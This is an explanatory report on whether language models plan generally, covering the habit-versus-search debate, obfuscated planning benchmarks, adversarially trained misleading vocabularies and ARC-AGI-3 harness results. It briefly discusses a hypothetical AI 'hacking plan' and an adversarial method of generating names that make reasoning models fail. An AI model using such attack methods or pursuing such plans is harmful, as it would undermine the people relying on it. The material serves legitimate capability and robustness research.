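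Gillen agrees that some facts are harder to retrieve than others, but thinks that methods of searching for them can be general. For example, a system could think of a hundred related things or consider where it might find the answer. Having such methods is a good reason to expect a system to try to plan in many domains, but a weaker reason to expect its plans to be good, because the search may miss the fact that matters.

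Gillen and MacDermott then discuss how unusual the hacking plan would be. Gillen claims that any truly novel six-month project would have more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than this plan does, so a system that can handle those parts should be able to handle the plan too. MacDermott has no refutation and wants more time to think. Neither has a precise measure of "different". Gillen first says the measure has to reflect what the training process can easily generalise, but later argues that with enough varied data this would hardly matter. MacDermott still thinks it matters a great deal.

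MacDermott also asks what would happen if developers trained a model to favour one scientist's research style. He expects this to change which strategies the model considers, without giving it a new goal. The model could then plan competently but overlook some effective options out of habit. Gillen accepts that training can produce such habits but doubts that they would last, because a model that is good at research might notice over several months that it never has certain kinds of ideas and try to correct this.

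The discussion continues in the comments below *Context-dependent consequentialism*, where one participant suggests that developers could limit this kind of reflection, so that a system reconsiders its methods but never its broader approach. The reply is that the limit would have to hold through six months of work on a seemingly impossible problem, even while it got in the way of the solution. The whole exchange relies on thought experiments about systems that didn't yet exist. Its main contribution is to identify a behavior researchers could measure, namely whether a model looks for useful knowledge outside the domains where it learned to plan.

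### Shaped behaviour and borrowed plans

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* questioned whether AI models would single-mindedly pursue one goal. In the online discussion that followed in 2026, one participant drew a related distinction between consequentialist reasoning and "shaped cognition". A programming agent that reasons about consequences would look for whatever actions make it most likely that the software gets written. A shaped agent would do the sorts of things that training had reinforced because they lead to good code. It might understand the argument for a drastic strategy without being motivated to follow it.

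This participant thought that people clearly use both habits and reasoning about consequences. Nobody could have reached the Moon without such reasoning, while experts in established fields often see the right move at once, and novices who try to work everything out make more mistakes. The two are also mixed, because habits determine which strategies a person considers, and carrying out a habit can involve some local planning. A critic replied that the value of reasoning about consequences is clearest under fierce competition with few restrictions, not in settled fields. Both could be right, since habits work best when conditions stay the same.

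In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a gradual spectrum from heuristics to agents. Simple heuristics may combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed units, an idea he traces to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. On this account, a network could acquire a capable planner without a separate planning mechanism appearing at any one moment.

A more radical proposal is that human long-term planning consists of many separate behaviours that people copy from one another. Its proponent gives the example of someone who orders a cake a week before they want to eat it. The pleasure comes too long after the order for trial and error to connect the two easily, but the person may have learned from others that people order ahead. Similarly, many students look at universities near the end of school because everyone around them does, rather than because they have compared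 possible futures. Over thousands of years, people copied successful behaviour more often, so culture accumulated habits that look planned.

The evidence for this proposal is mostly introspection, and the examples are familiar activities, where we would expect copying to be enough. The proposal also covers only long-term planning. The mice that found short routes through new mazes hadn't learned to do so from other mice. People can also combine copied habits in ways nobody taught them, and the proposal needs to explain how they choose the combination.

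If planning is assembled from learned habits, language models may have an easy way to learn it, since people have written down an enormous number of plans, checklists and explanations of their reasoning. It is harder to say what imitation alone could achieve. The discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* includes a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. Humans in a comparable position invented writing, science and most of the planning habits they now pass on. If the models only recombined what they started with, that would suggest that inventing new habits takes something that copying doesn't provide.

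### Where the predictions differ

The position could become impossible to refute if "habit" is defined too broadly. Noticing what is missing and looking for it can be a habit, but a system with enough such habits could plan in almost any domain, so it would have a general-purpose planner, even if that planner was made of habits. To differ from its rivals, the position has to predict how planning changes with practice or where planning fails.

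The view that general planning is assembled from learned habits differs from two of the alternatives in what it predicts about practice. The planner LAMA takes about as long to solve a problem the hundredth time as the first. If competence is mostly domain knowledge, a system should do badly in a new domain until it acquires that knowledge. If planning is assembled from habits, a system like Soar should succeed slowly at first and then quickly. In reasoning models, training on one type of problem should shorten the written reasoning for that type without reducing accuracy, while unfamiliar problems still take long. But Wentworth's account of a general search inside a network makes much the same prediction, because it also allows for stored shortcuts.

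Transfer is a better way to test this view against Wentworth's. Researchers could train a network to plan deliveries and then explain two new domains to it equally fully. One might involve moving patients between hospital wards, which requires nearly the same steps as moving packages. The other might use the same trucks but require the network to work backwards from a limited supply of fuel. If planning is a collection of habits, training on deliveries should help more with the hospital problem than with the fuel problem. A general search should do about equally well on both if they are equally hard to search. Researchers would have to estimate how many steps each domain shares with deliveries before seeing the results, as Singley and Anderson did, because otherwise they could explain any result by choosing a convenient measure of overlap.

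An experiment more like the fortress one would help test the dispute between Gillen and MacDermott. Researchers could give a model problems that it can solve only by using a fact from an unrelated subject, after checking that it knows the fact. They would then compare its success with and without a hint about where to look. In people, the hint made a large difference. Gillen's argument implies that this gap should shrink in many subjects as models get better at research. If MacDermott is right, the gap could remain large wherever training hadn't taught a model to plan, even if the model was an excellent researcher.

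## Whether language models can plan when the names mean nothing

An action called "load" gives a lot away. Anyone who knows what loading is can guess that the package has to be next to the truck and will then travel with it, without reading the rules. A language model has read about countless deliveries, so when it writes a correct delivery plan, the plan might come from working through the rules or from familiarity with trucks. Researchers try to tell these apart with obfuscated tasks, in which they replace every name with a meaningless string but keep the structure. The loading action from the delivery problem might then look like this:

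```
(:action k3xq
  :parameters (?a - m81 ?b - w7f ?c - r0p)
  :precondition (and (zz4 ?b ?c) (zz4 ?a ?c))
  :effect (and (h2v ?a ?b) (not (zz4 ?a ?c))))
```

The action has the same preconditions and effects, so the same five steps, under their new names, still solve the problem. Renaming makes no difference to LAMA, which guides its search by ignoring every effect that contains a "not". *GADAR* (2026) describes a planner that learns from examples but is also unaffected by renaming, by design. It turns each task into a graph, and its developers automatically check that a task and its renamed copy produce identical graphs. A language model has no such guarantee, because the names are part of the text it reads. If it depends on familiar words, its score should fall sharply when they are replaced.

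Drew McDermott used this test before language models, when he put obfuscated domains into the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the entrants were truly domain-independent (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*).

### Mystery Blocksworld

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models. They worried that most claims about planning in these models came from common-sense tasks, where planning is hard to distinguish from retrieval. Their benchmark has eight kinds of test, including writing a plan, checking one and replanning after an unexpected change. It began with two domains: Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build particular stacks, and Logistics, which involves deliveries. Both also come in obfuscated versions that replace the names with misleading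 words or random strings.

The misleading version of Blocksworld became known as Mystery Blocksworld. In it, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks each. Without a worked example, it solved 210 with the ordinary names, one with the misleading names, and none with random strings. Adding a worked example raised the number solved with misleading names to only 26, and using an example that tracked the state after every action raised it to 54.

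In another test, a plan checker pointed out GPT-4's mistakes and let it try again up to 15 times. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 previously failed problems with ordinary names, but only 5 of 50 with misleading ones. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change".

That standard may be too strict. They also gave ordinary Blocksworld problems to 50 people, 39 of whom found a valid plan, but they didn't report a human score for the version with attacking and feasting. People would surely find that version harder too. A drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that a system can't plan, although a drop from 210 to one suggests that it has little, if any, general planning ability.

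In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, generalizes from these results. He calls language models "giant non-veridical memories", meaning huge memories whose contents aren't reliably true, and compares them to fast, intuitive thinking. On this view, a model retrieves something that resembles a plan. The 2023 study, which he co-wrote, divides planning into two parts. The first is finding out which actions exist and what they do. The second is choosing and ordering actions so that they achieve the goal without interfering with one another. Language models contain a lot of information that helps with the first part. A model's wedding plan can look impressive because the second part hardly matters for a wedding or because nobody checks it strictly.

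*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, a week after OpenAI released it. The model solved 97.8% of the same 600 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings as names. None of the earlier language models the researchers tested with similarly plain prompts had reached 5% with misleading names. They suggested that o1-preview might be an "approximate reasoner", whereas its predecessors were approximate retrievers.

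o1-preview was still far from a reliable planner. Its score fell to 23.6% on 110 Blocksworld problems that had ordinary names but needed at least 20 steps, so strange names weren't its only difficulty. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the smaller problems under every set of names, in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds with ordinary names and 111 seconds with random strings, and cost about $42 per hundred problems.

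### Frontier models against competition winners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder version of the test. They updated it in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The largest here had 477 blocks, and some plans exceeded 1,000 steps.

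Each model received the PDDL files for one task, worked examples from two other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program or call a planner. A validation program checked every action in every plan. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. The best, Scorpion Maidu, had won the 2023 competition's track for planners that may return any valid plan.

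With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA solved 204. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 20 to zero.

The totals hide large differences between domains:

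| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5, original names | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
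| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every Spanner task, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but Gemini solved only 16 Rovers tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31. Classical planners contain no knowledge of any particular domain, yet their results are uneven too. LAMA solved all 45 lift tasks, but only 15 Spanner tasks and 10 floor-painting tasks. Gemini's uneven results therefore don't show that it has a collection of separate skills and no general planner.

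Spanner shows how a general method can struggle with an easy problem. Each spanner wears out after one use and the agent can't go back for more, so it has to pick up enough spanners on the way to the nuts. A planner guided by the delete relaxation ignores this wear. One spanner can tighten every nut in the relaxed problem, so the planner's estimates don't favor collecting more. Someone who reads the rules can see the solution at once, and it works for any number of nuts.

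Corrêa and colleagues found that language models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats, such as Spanner and Childsnack. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table and then built the goal. This recipe works for any Blocksworld problem and needs almost no search. Gemini's success may therefore come more from finding a good recipe and applying it for hundreds of steps without error than from comparing possible sequences of actions. Under Wentworth's definition, this could still count as general-purpose search if the model can work out such recipes for unfamiliar domains. If it can only reproduce recipes from its training, the result supports the view that competence is mostly domain knowledge.

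### Recognising the domain behind the disguise

The new tasks came from existing domains. Researchers have published papers and programs about Blocksworld and Sokoban for decades, so a model might identify a domain from its structure and use what it remembers. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it does this. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport when every name was a random string, though Corrêa and colleagues never saw it identify the other four domains.

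Random names lowered Gemini's score about as much in the domains it recognised as in those it apparently didn't. In the four it recognised, it lost 11 tasks across three and gained four in Transport, a net loss of seven out of 104. In the others, it lost four tasks in Childsnack and one each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner, a total of seven out of 141. If recognition were responsible for the high score with random names, Gemini should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise.

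Small differences in these numbers don't mean much, since each model had one attempt per task. Replacing names with random strings shouldn't make a delivery easier to plan, so the gain of four in Transport is probably chance, and losses of one to four could be as well. The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model could use a half-remembered strategy without naming the domain. It may also know many problems like Childsnack under other names. But the pattern is hard to explain if Gemini's ability depended mainly on knowing which famous puzzle it had been given.

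The evidence for the weaker models is less favourable. In the four domains that Gemini recognised, GPT-5 lost 30 of the 73 tasks it had solved, or 41%. In the others it lost 23 of 132, or 17%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% in the recognised domains and 24% in the others. The models may have learned the most about these four domains, in which case the original names would have let them draw on the most useful knowledge. The recognised domains may also leave less room for error. In Sokoban, for example, the agent can't pull a box back out of a corner.

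*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as a problem about detaching and reattaching the nodes of a graph, with no mention of blocks, towers or a table. Gemini 3 Pro had to gather blocks from many towers into a single stack. In the ordinary version, it solved some problems with more than 100 such blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently after 150. When the researchers increased the height, number and complexity of the towers together, the model made mistakes earlier in the graph version, but also solved some larger problems than it did in the ordinary version.

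This is good evidence that the model wasn't just reacting to words like "unstack". But "detach", "leaf" and "root" are also meaningful words, so the researchers replaced one helpful vocabulary with another. They also placed the blocks so that each tower could be cleared separately, which makes a simple method optimal. When they put two of the required blocks in each tower, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. It seems to have had a good method for the simpler arrangement and to have used a less efficient one when that method no longer applied.

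### Effort, length and cost

Gemini wrote considerably more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, where random strings replaced ordinary words, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). Familiar names therefore seem to reduce the reasoning the model needs, even when it can plan without them. If planning consists of learned habits, we would expect this, because familiar names let a system use results it has already stored. The result is also compatible with a general planner that uses names as a heuristic.

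Bohnet and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. They take this as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. A search that tried many alternatives would probably have needed more reasoning per step as the problems grew. Failures were concentrated among the longest pieces of reasoning, so some may have been caused by a limit on reasoning length rather than a lack of ability.

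Several valid plans in the study by Corrêa and colleagues had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for the lift domain. A single impossible action would have made the plan invalid. Earlier language models often failed within a dozen steps, so the newer ones keep track of a changing situation far better, however they do it.

Language models need far more computing power than classical planners to do this. The planners typically needed seconds on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips just to run. The planners also never return an invalid plan, whereas a language model's plan needs checking. These are good reasons to use a classical planner for a problem already written in PDDL. They have less bearing on whether planning is separable from domain competence, since a slow and unreliable general planner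 is still general. But the score of 245 against 234 isn't an equal comparison, because the planners might have solved more tasks with comparable computing power.

### Names chosen to cause trouble

Models may handle random strings more easily than other replacement names. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 35 games by asking them to work out the state of play several moves ahead. Renaming everything in the rules lowered their scores only mildly. Random strings lowered scores the least and ordinary dictionary words the most, apparently because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules. In 2024, o1-preview had scored lower with random strings than with misleading words, but the researchers had also changed the format of the problems.

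Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, took this further by training a small language model to invent the worst possible names. The small model proposed a new vocabulary for a task, a reasoning model tried to plan with it, and training rewarded the small model mainly when the plan failed. It also earned a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. Obadinma and Zhu used a solver to confirm that every renamed task still had a solution. They then gave the tasks to two reasoning models from 2025, with these success rates when the models planned in a single attempt:

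| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Names trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to a given object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to a given object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

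The tasks are easy, and a planner that ignores names would score the same in all three columns. The small model never trained against o4-mini, so the weakness isn't limited to one system.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each misleading name stood for. It got most of them right, even in the vocabularies where its planning had failed. When they rewrote the tasks with its own translations, it planned well. The model could interpret the rules and could plan, but it couldn't reliably do both at once. By contrast, GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld had risen only to 10% when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a complete translation back into ordinary words.

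Those who think planning is a general ability can say that DeepSeek-R1 had this ability but failed to use it, much as the models that Everitt and colleagues tested often did not fully use their skills. A sceptic can answer that the model had to turn the problem back into familiar words before it could plan, as one would expect if its planning depends on knowledge attached to those words. Researchers could test this by having the model translate the names into different random strings. If the benefit comes from writing out a clear list of rules, translating into random strings should help about as much as translating into English.

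Partial renaming also lowers success rates. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. With so few problems, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, but the model still solved 40% without meaningful names for actions or relations, so it wasn't relying on those names alone. Its success rate also fell far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though its problems were much smaller.

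### What the rules give away

Other recent work casts more doubt on language models' planning skills, even when the names are meaningful. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) tested components of planning, such as listing every action possible in a given state, and all but a few models scored below 65%. These scores are hard to reconcile with valid plans of several hundred steps, unless the models that can write such plans are among the exceptions or writing a plan takes a different skill. It may well take a different skill, since a planner that follows a recipe needs only one suitable action at each step, not a complete list.

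In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, from five domains. When a model had to write out a whole plan, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When models acted one step at a time, the best result was 40%. Acting step by step needn't have been harder, because an agent could have asked for the full description, made a complete plan and then carried it out. Instead, the agents changed things much more often than they checked the current state, and most failures came from attempting an impossible action, which ended the run. The four models included the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the scores are weak evidence of how Gemini 3.1 Pro would do. But they show that a system can plan fairly well and still not use that ability when it acts.

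The models also recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of runs. In 2024, o1-preview identified 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems, or 16% with random names, and usually invented a plan for the rest. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test whether models recognise impossible tasks, because they counted only valid plans. A system can establish that no plan exists by searching every possibility, but may have no way to detect this if it follows a recipe instead.

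Obfuscation removes only one source of domain knowledge. The models still receive a complete and correct list of actions, including what each one requires and changes, in a notation they have seen many times. The tasks involve no hidden information or chance. The test therefore provides the first of the two parts of planning that Valmeekam and colleagues described and measures the second. The 231 tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved are strong evidence that a language model can do the second part without familiar names, at least in domains whose structure it may have seen before. They don't show whether it could have learned by trial and error that k3xq works only when the truck and the package are in the same city.

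## Whether models can plan in games whose rules they must discover

A system could find out when the action k3xq works by trying it in different places and watching what happens. It would then be building its own domain model, and every experiment would use up an action. This is harder than planning from a supplied list of rules, because the system can't plan until it has discovered the rules, and sometimes the goal as well.

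### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it is at a given task. Two delivery systems might score the same on a test of skill even though one needed a million practice deliveries and the other needed ten. The difference would only appear when both had to learn something new. Developers can produce skill in almost any domain with enough data, so skill alone is poor evidence of a general ability.

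Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a third test, a set of 135 small games.

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to click a cell, and nothing moves between turns. The prompt instructs the model to win the game but doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

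The designers wanted players to need only "core knowledge", which includes the ideas that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". As in obfuscated planning tasks, players therefore can't infer the rules from familiar cues. The designers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

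Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models through the developers' servers, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The public games are easier, and the hidden ones deliberately use different mechanics, so public and semi-private scores are not comparable.

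ARC Prize's report that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one on their first attempt. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 public games, and 145 of those attempts succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

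ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human baseline by the player's number of actions and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 115%. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed that level on their first attempt. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more.

Suppose a model plays a game with six levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
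|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the model scores 5.5 / 21, or 26%. ARC Prize stopped it on level 5 because it had used five times as many actions as the baseline, and finishing then would have earned only 4% of the credit for that level. A model that completed all six levels with twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%, slightly less than the model that failed two of them. A low score can therefore mean that a model didn't finish, or that it finished but used many more actions than the baseline.

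Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. A player that works out the consequences of a move in advance therefore tends to score better than one that tries everything.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%. Gemini also solved nearly two-thirds of the planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues had disguised with random names, but for those tasks it was given a complete list of rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both newer models.

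Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between calls and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

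ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores for several newer models with the Standard harness, which make the effect of the harness easier to see:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
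| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Even the ranking of models depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by two with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise from 7.8%.

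### A planner that forgets its reasoning

OpenAI investigated the effect of memory in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once the total passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the limit allows only about 42 frames, fewer than a single level may need.

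OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier hidden reasoning available, and compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

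OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but neither setting gives the model any information about the games. A person who could plan would also play badly if they forgot every thought after each move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet saw "a potential parity issue" if each developer chose its own settings, but accepted this as long as developers clearly reported the settings and cost.

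The September results suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning:

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning turned off than with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, it also did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which that harness keeps.

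The harness explains only part of Astra's score. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two settings in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra reached 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones, so most of that difference must come from the model. ARC Prize says the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with it. A model that loses nearly 40 points because it wrote poor notes therefore has a real weakness, since deciding what to remember is part of carrying out a long plan.

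There is more reason to credit the model with the planning when the harness supplies only memory than when it supplies strategy. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games and that they partly measure their designers' intelligence. The results are also evidence that the model could follow a plan through an unfamiliar game with suitable support.

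### Rules written as programs

Some harnesses tell the model to write down the game's rules as a program. Schema is an example. The general method is:

1. The model makes some moves and records what happens.
2. It writes a program that takes a game state and an action and predicts the next state.
3. It runs the program on the recorded moves and fixes any wrong predictions.
4. It looks for a winning sequence of actions inside the program, where mistakes cost nothing.
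5. It plays that sequence in the real game, and returns to step 2 if the game doesn't behave as predicted.

This is close to how a classical planner such as LAMA works, except that a language model writes the rules after experimenting. If an ordinary search program then finds the moves, the planning is separate from the domain model by design. The language model discovers the rules and recognises that a search would help. One agent that worked this way with GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58%, although the same model scored 0.43% on the semi-private games with the official harness. The public games are easier, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

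Models can use this method even when the harness doesn't prescribe it. PRO-LONG keeps the full history of a game in a log and lets the model search it and run code. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by a maker of agent-building software, cites research in which PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema and a similar harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens.

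Extra machinery can hurt performance. ARC Prize notes that one prize-winning entry in the first round of its 2026 competition, built on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored best with all the extra machinery turned off.

Astra had nowhere to run code and invented a shorthand for its notes. It recorded the state of one game as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. In another game it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of particular colours. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic models of the games. They contain much of what a PDDL task contains, including objects, the current state and the effects of actions.

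With the Standard harness, the notes were the only part of Astra's thinking that carried over from one move to the next, so they must have helped guide its play. But they don't show how Astra arrived at a plan. It could have compared several sequences of moves, or recognised a familiar kind of arrangement and known what to do.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win. The finding suggests that the main obstacle for earlier models was discovering and remembering the rules, rather than planning with them. This is consistent with the idea that planning and building a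 domain model are different abilities, although a model's play in a game it misunderstands is little evidence of how well it can plan.

The best run used actions efficiently, but it cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each success.

### Whether training on similar games explains the scores

*ARC-AGI-3*, which introduced the games, claimed that the reasoning models of the time could automate a domain only if they had enough knowledge of it and could check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". That is too strong a claim about people, since most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to apply the fortress story to the tumour problem without a hint. The paper now seems to overstate the limits of models too, unless training had already given Astra extensive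 experience of similar games.

That possibility is realistic, because a developer can have a model invent puzzles in a given style and solve them, then check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Such training could make almost any unseen puzzle resemble one the model had already practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. In one trial, Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoned with the colours that ARC puzzles assign to each number, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

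High scores on the earlier tests didn't guarantee success at the games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, a November model, at 81.7% and 2.55%. The ability to infer a rule from examples someone else chose evidently isn't enough to discover rules through one's own actions, at least with the harnesses ARC Prize used.

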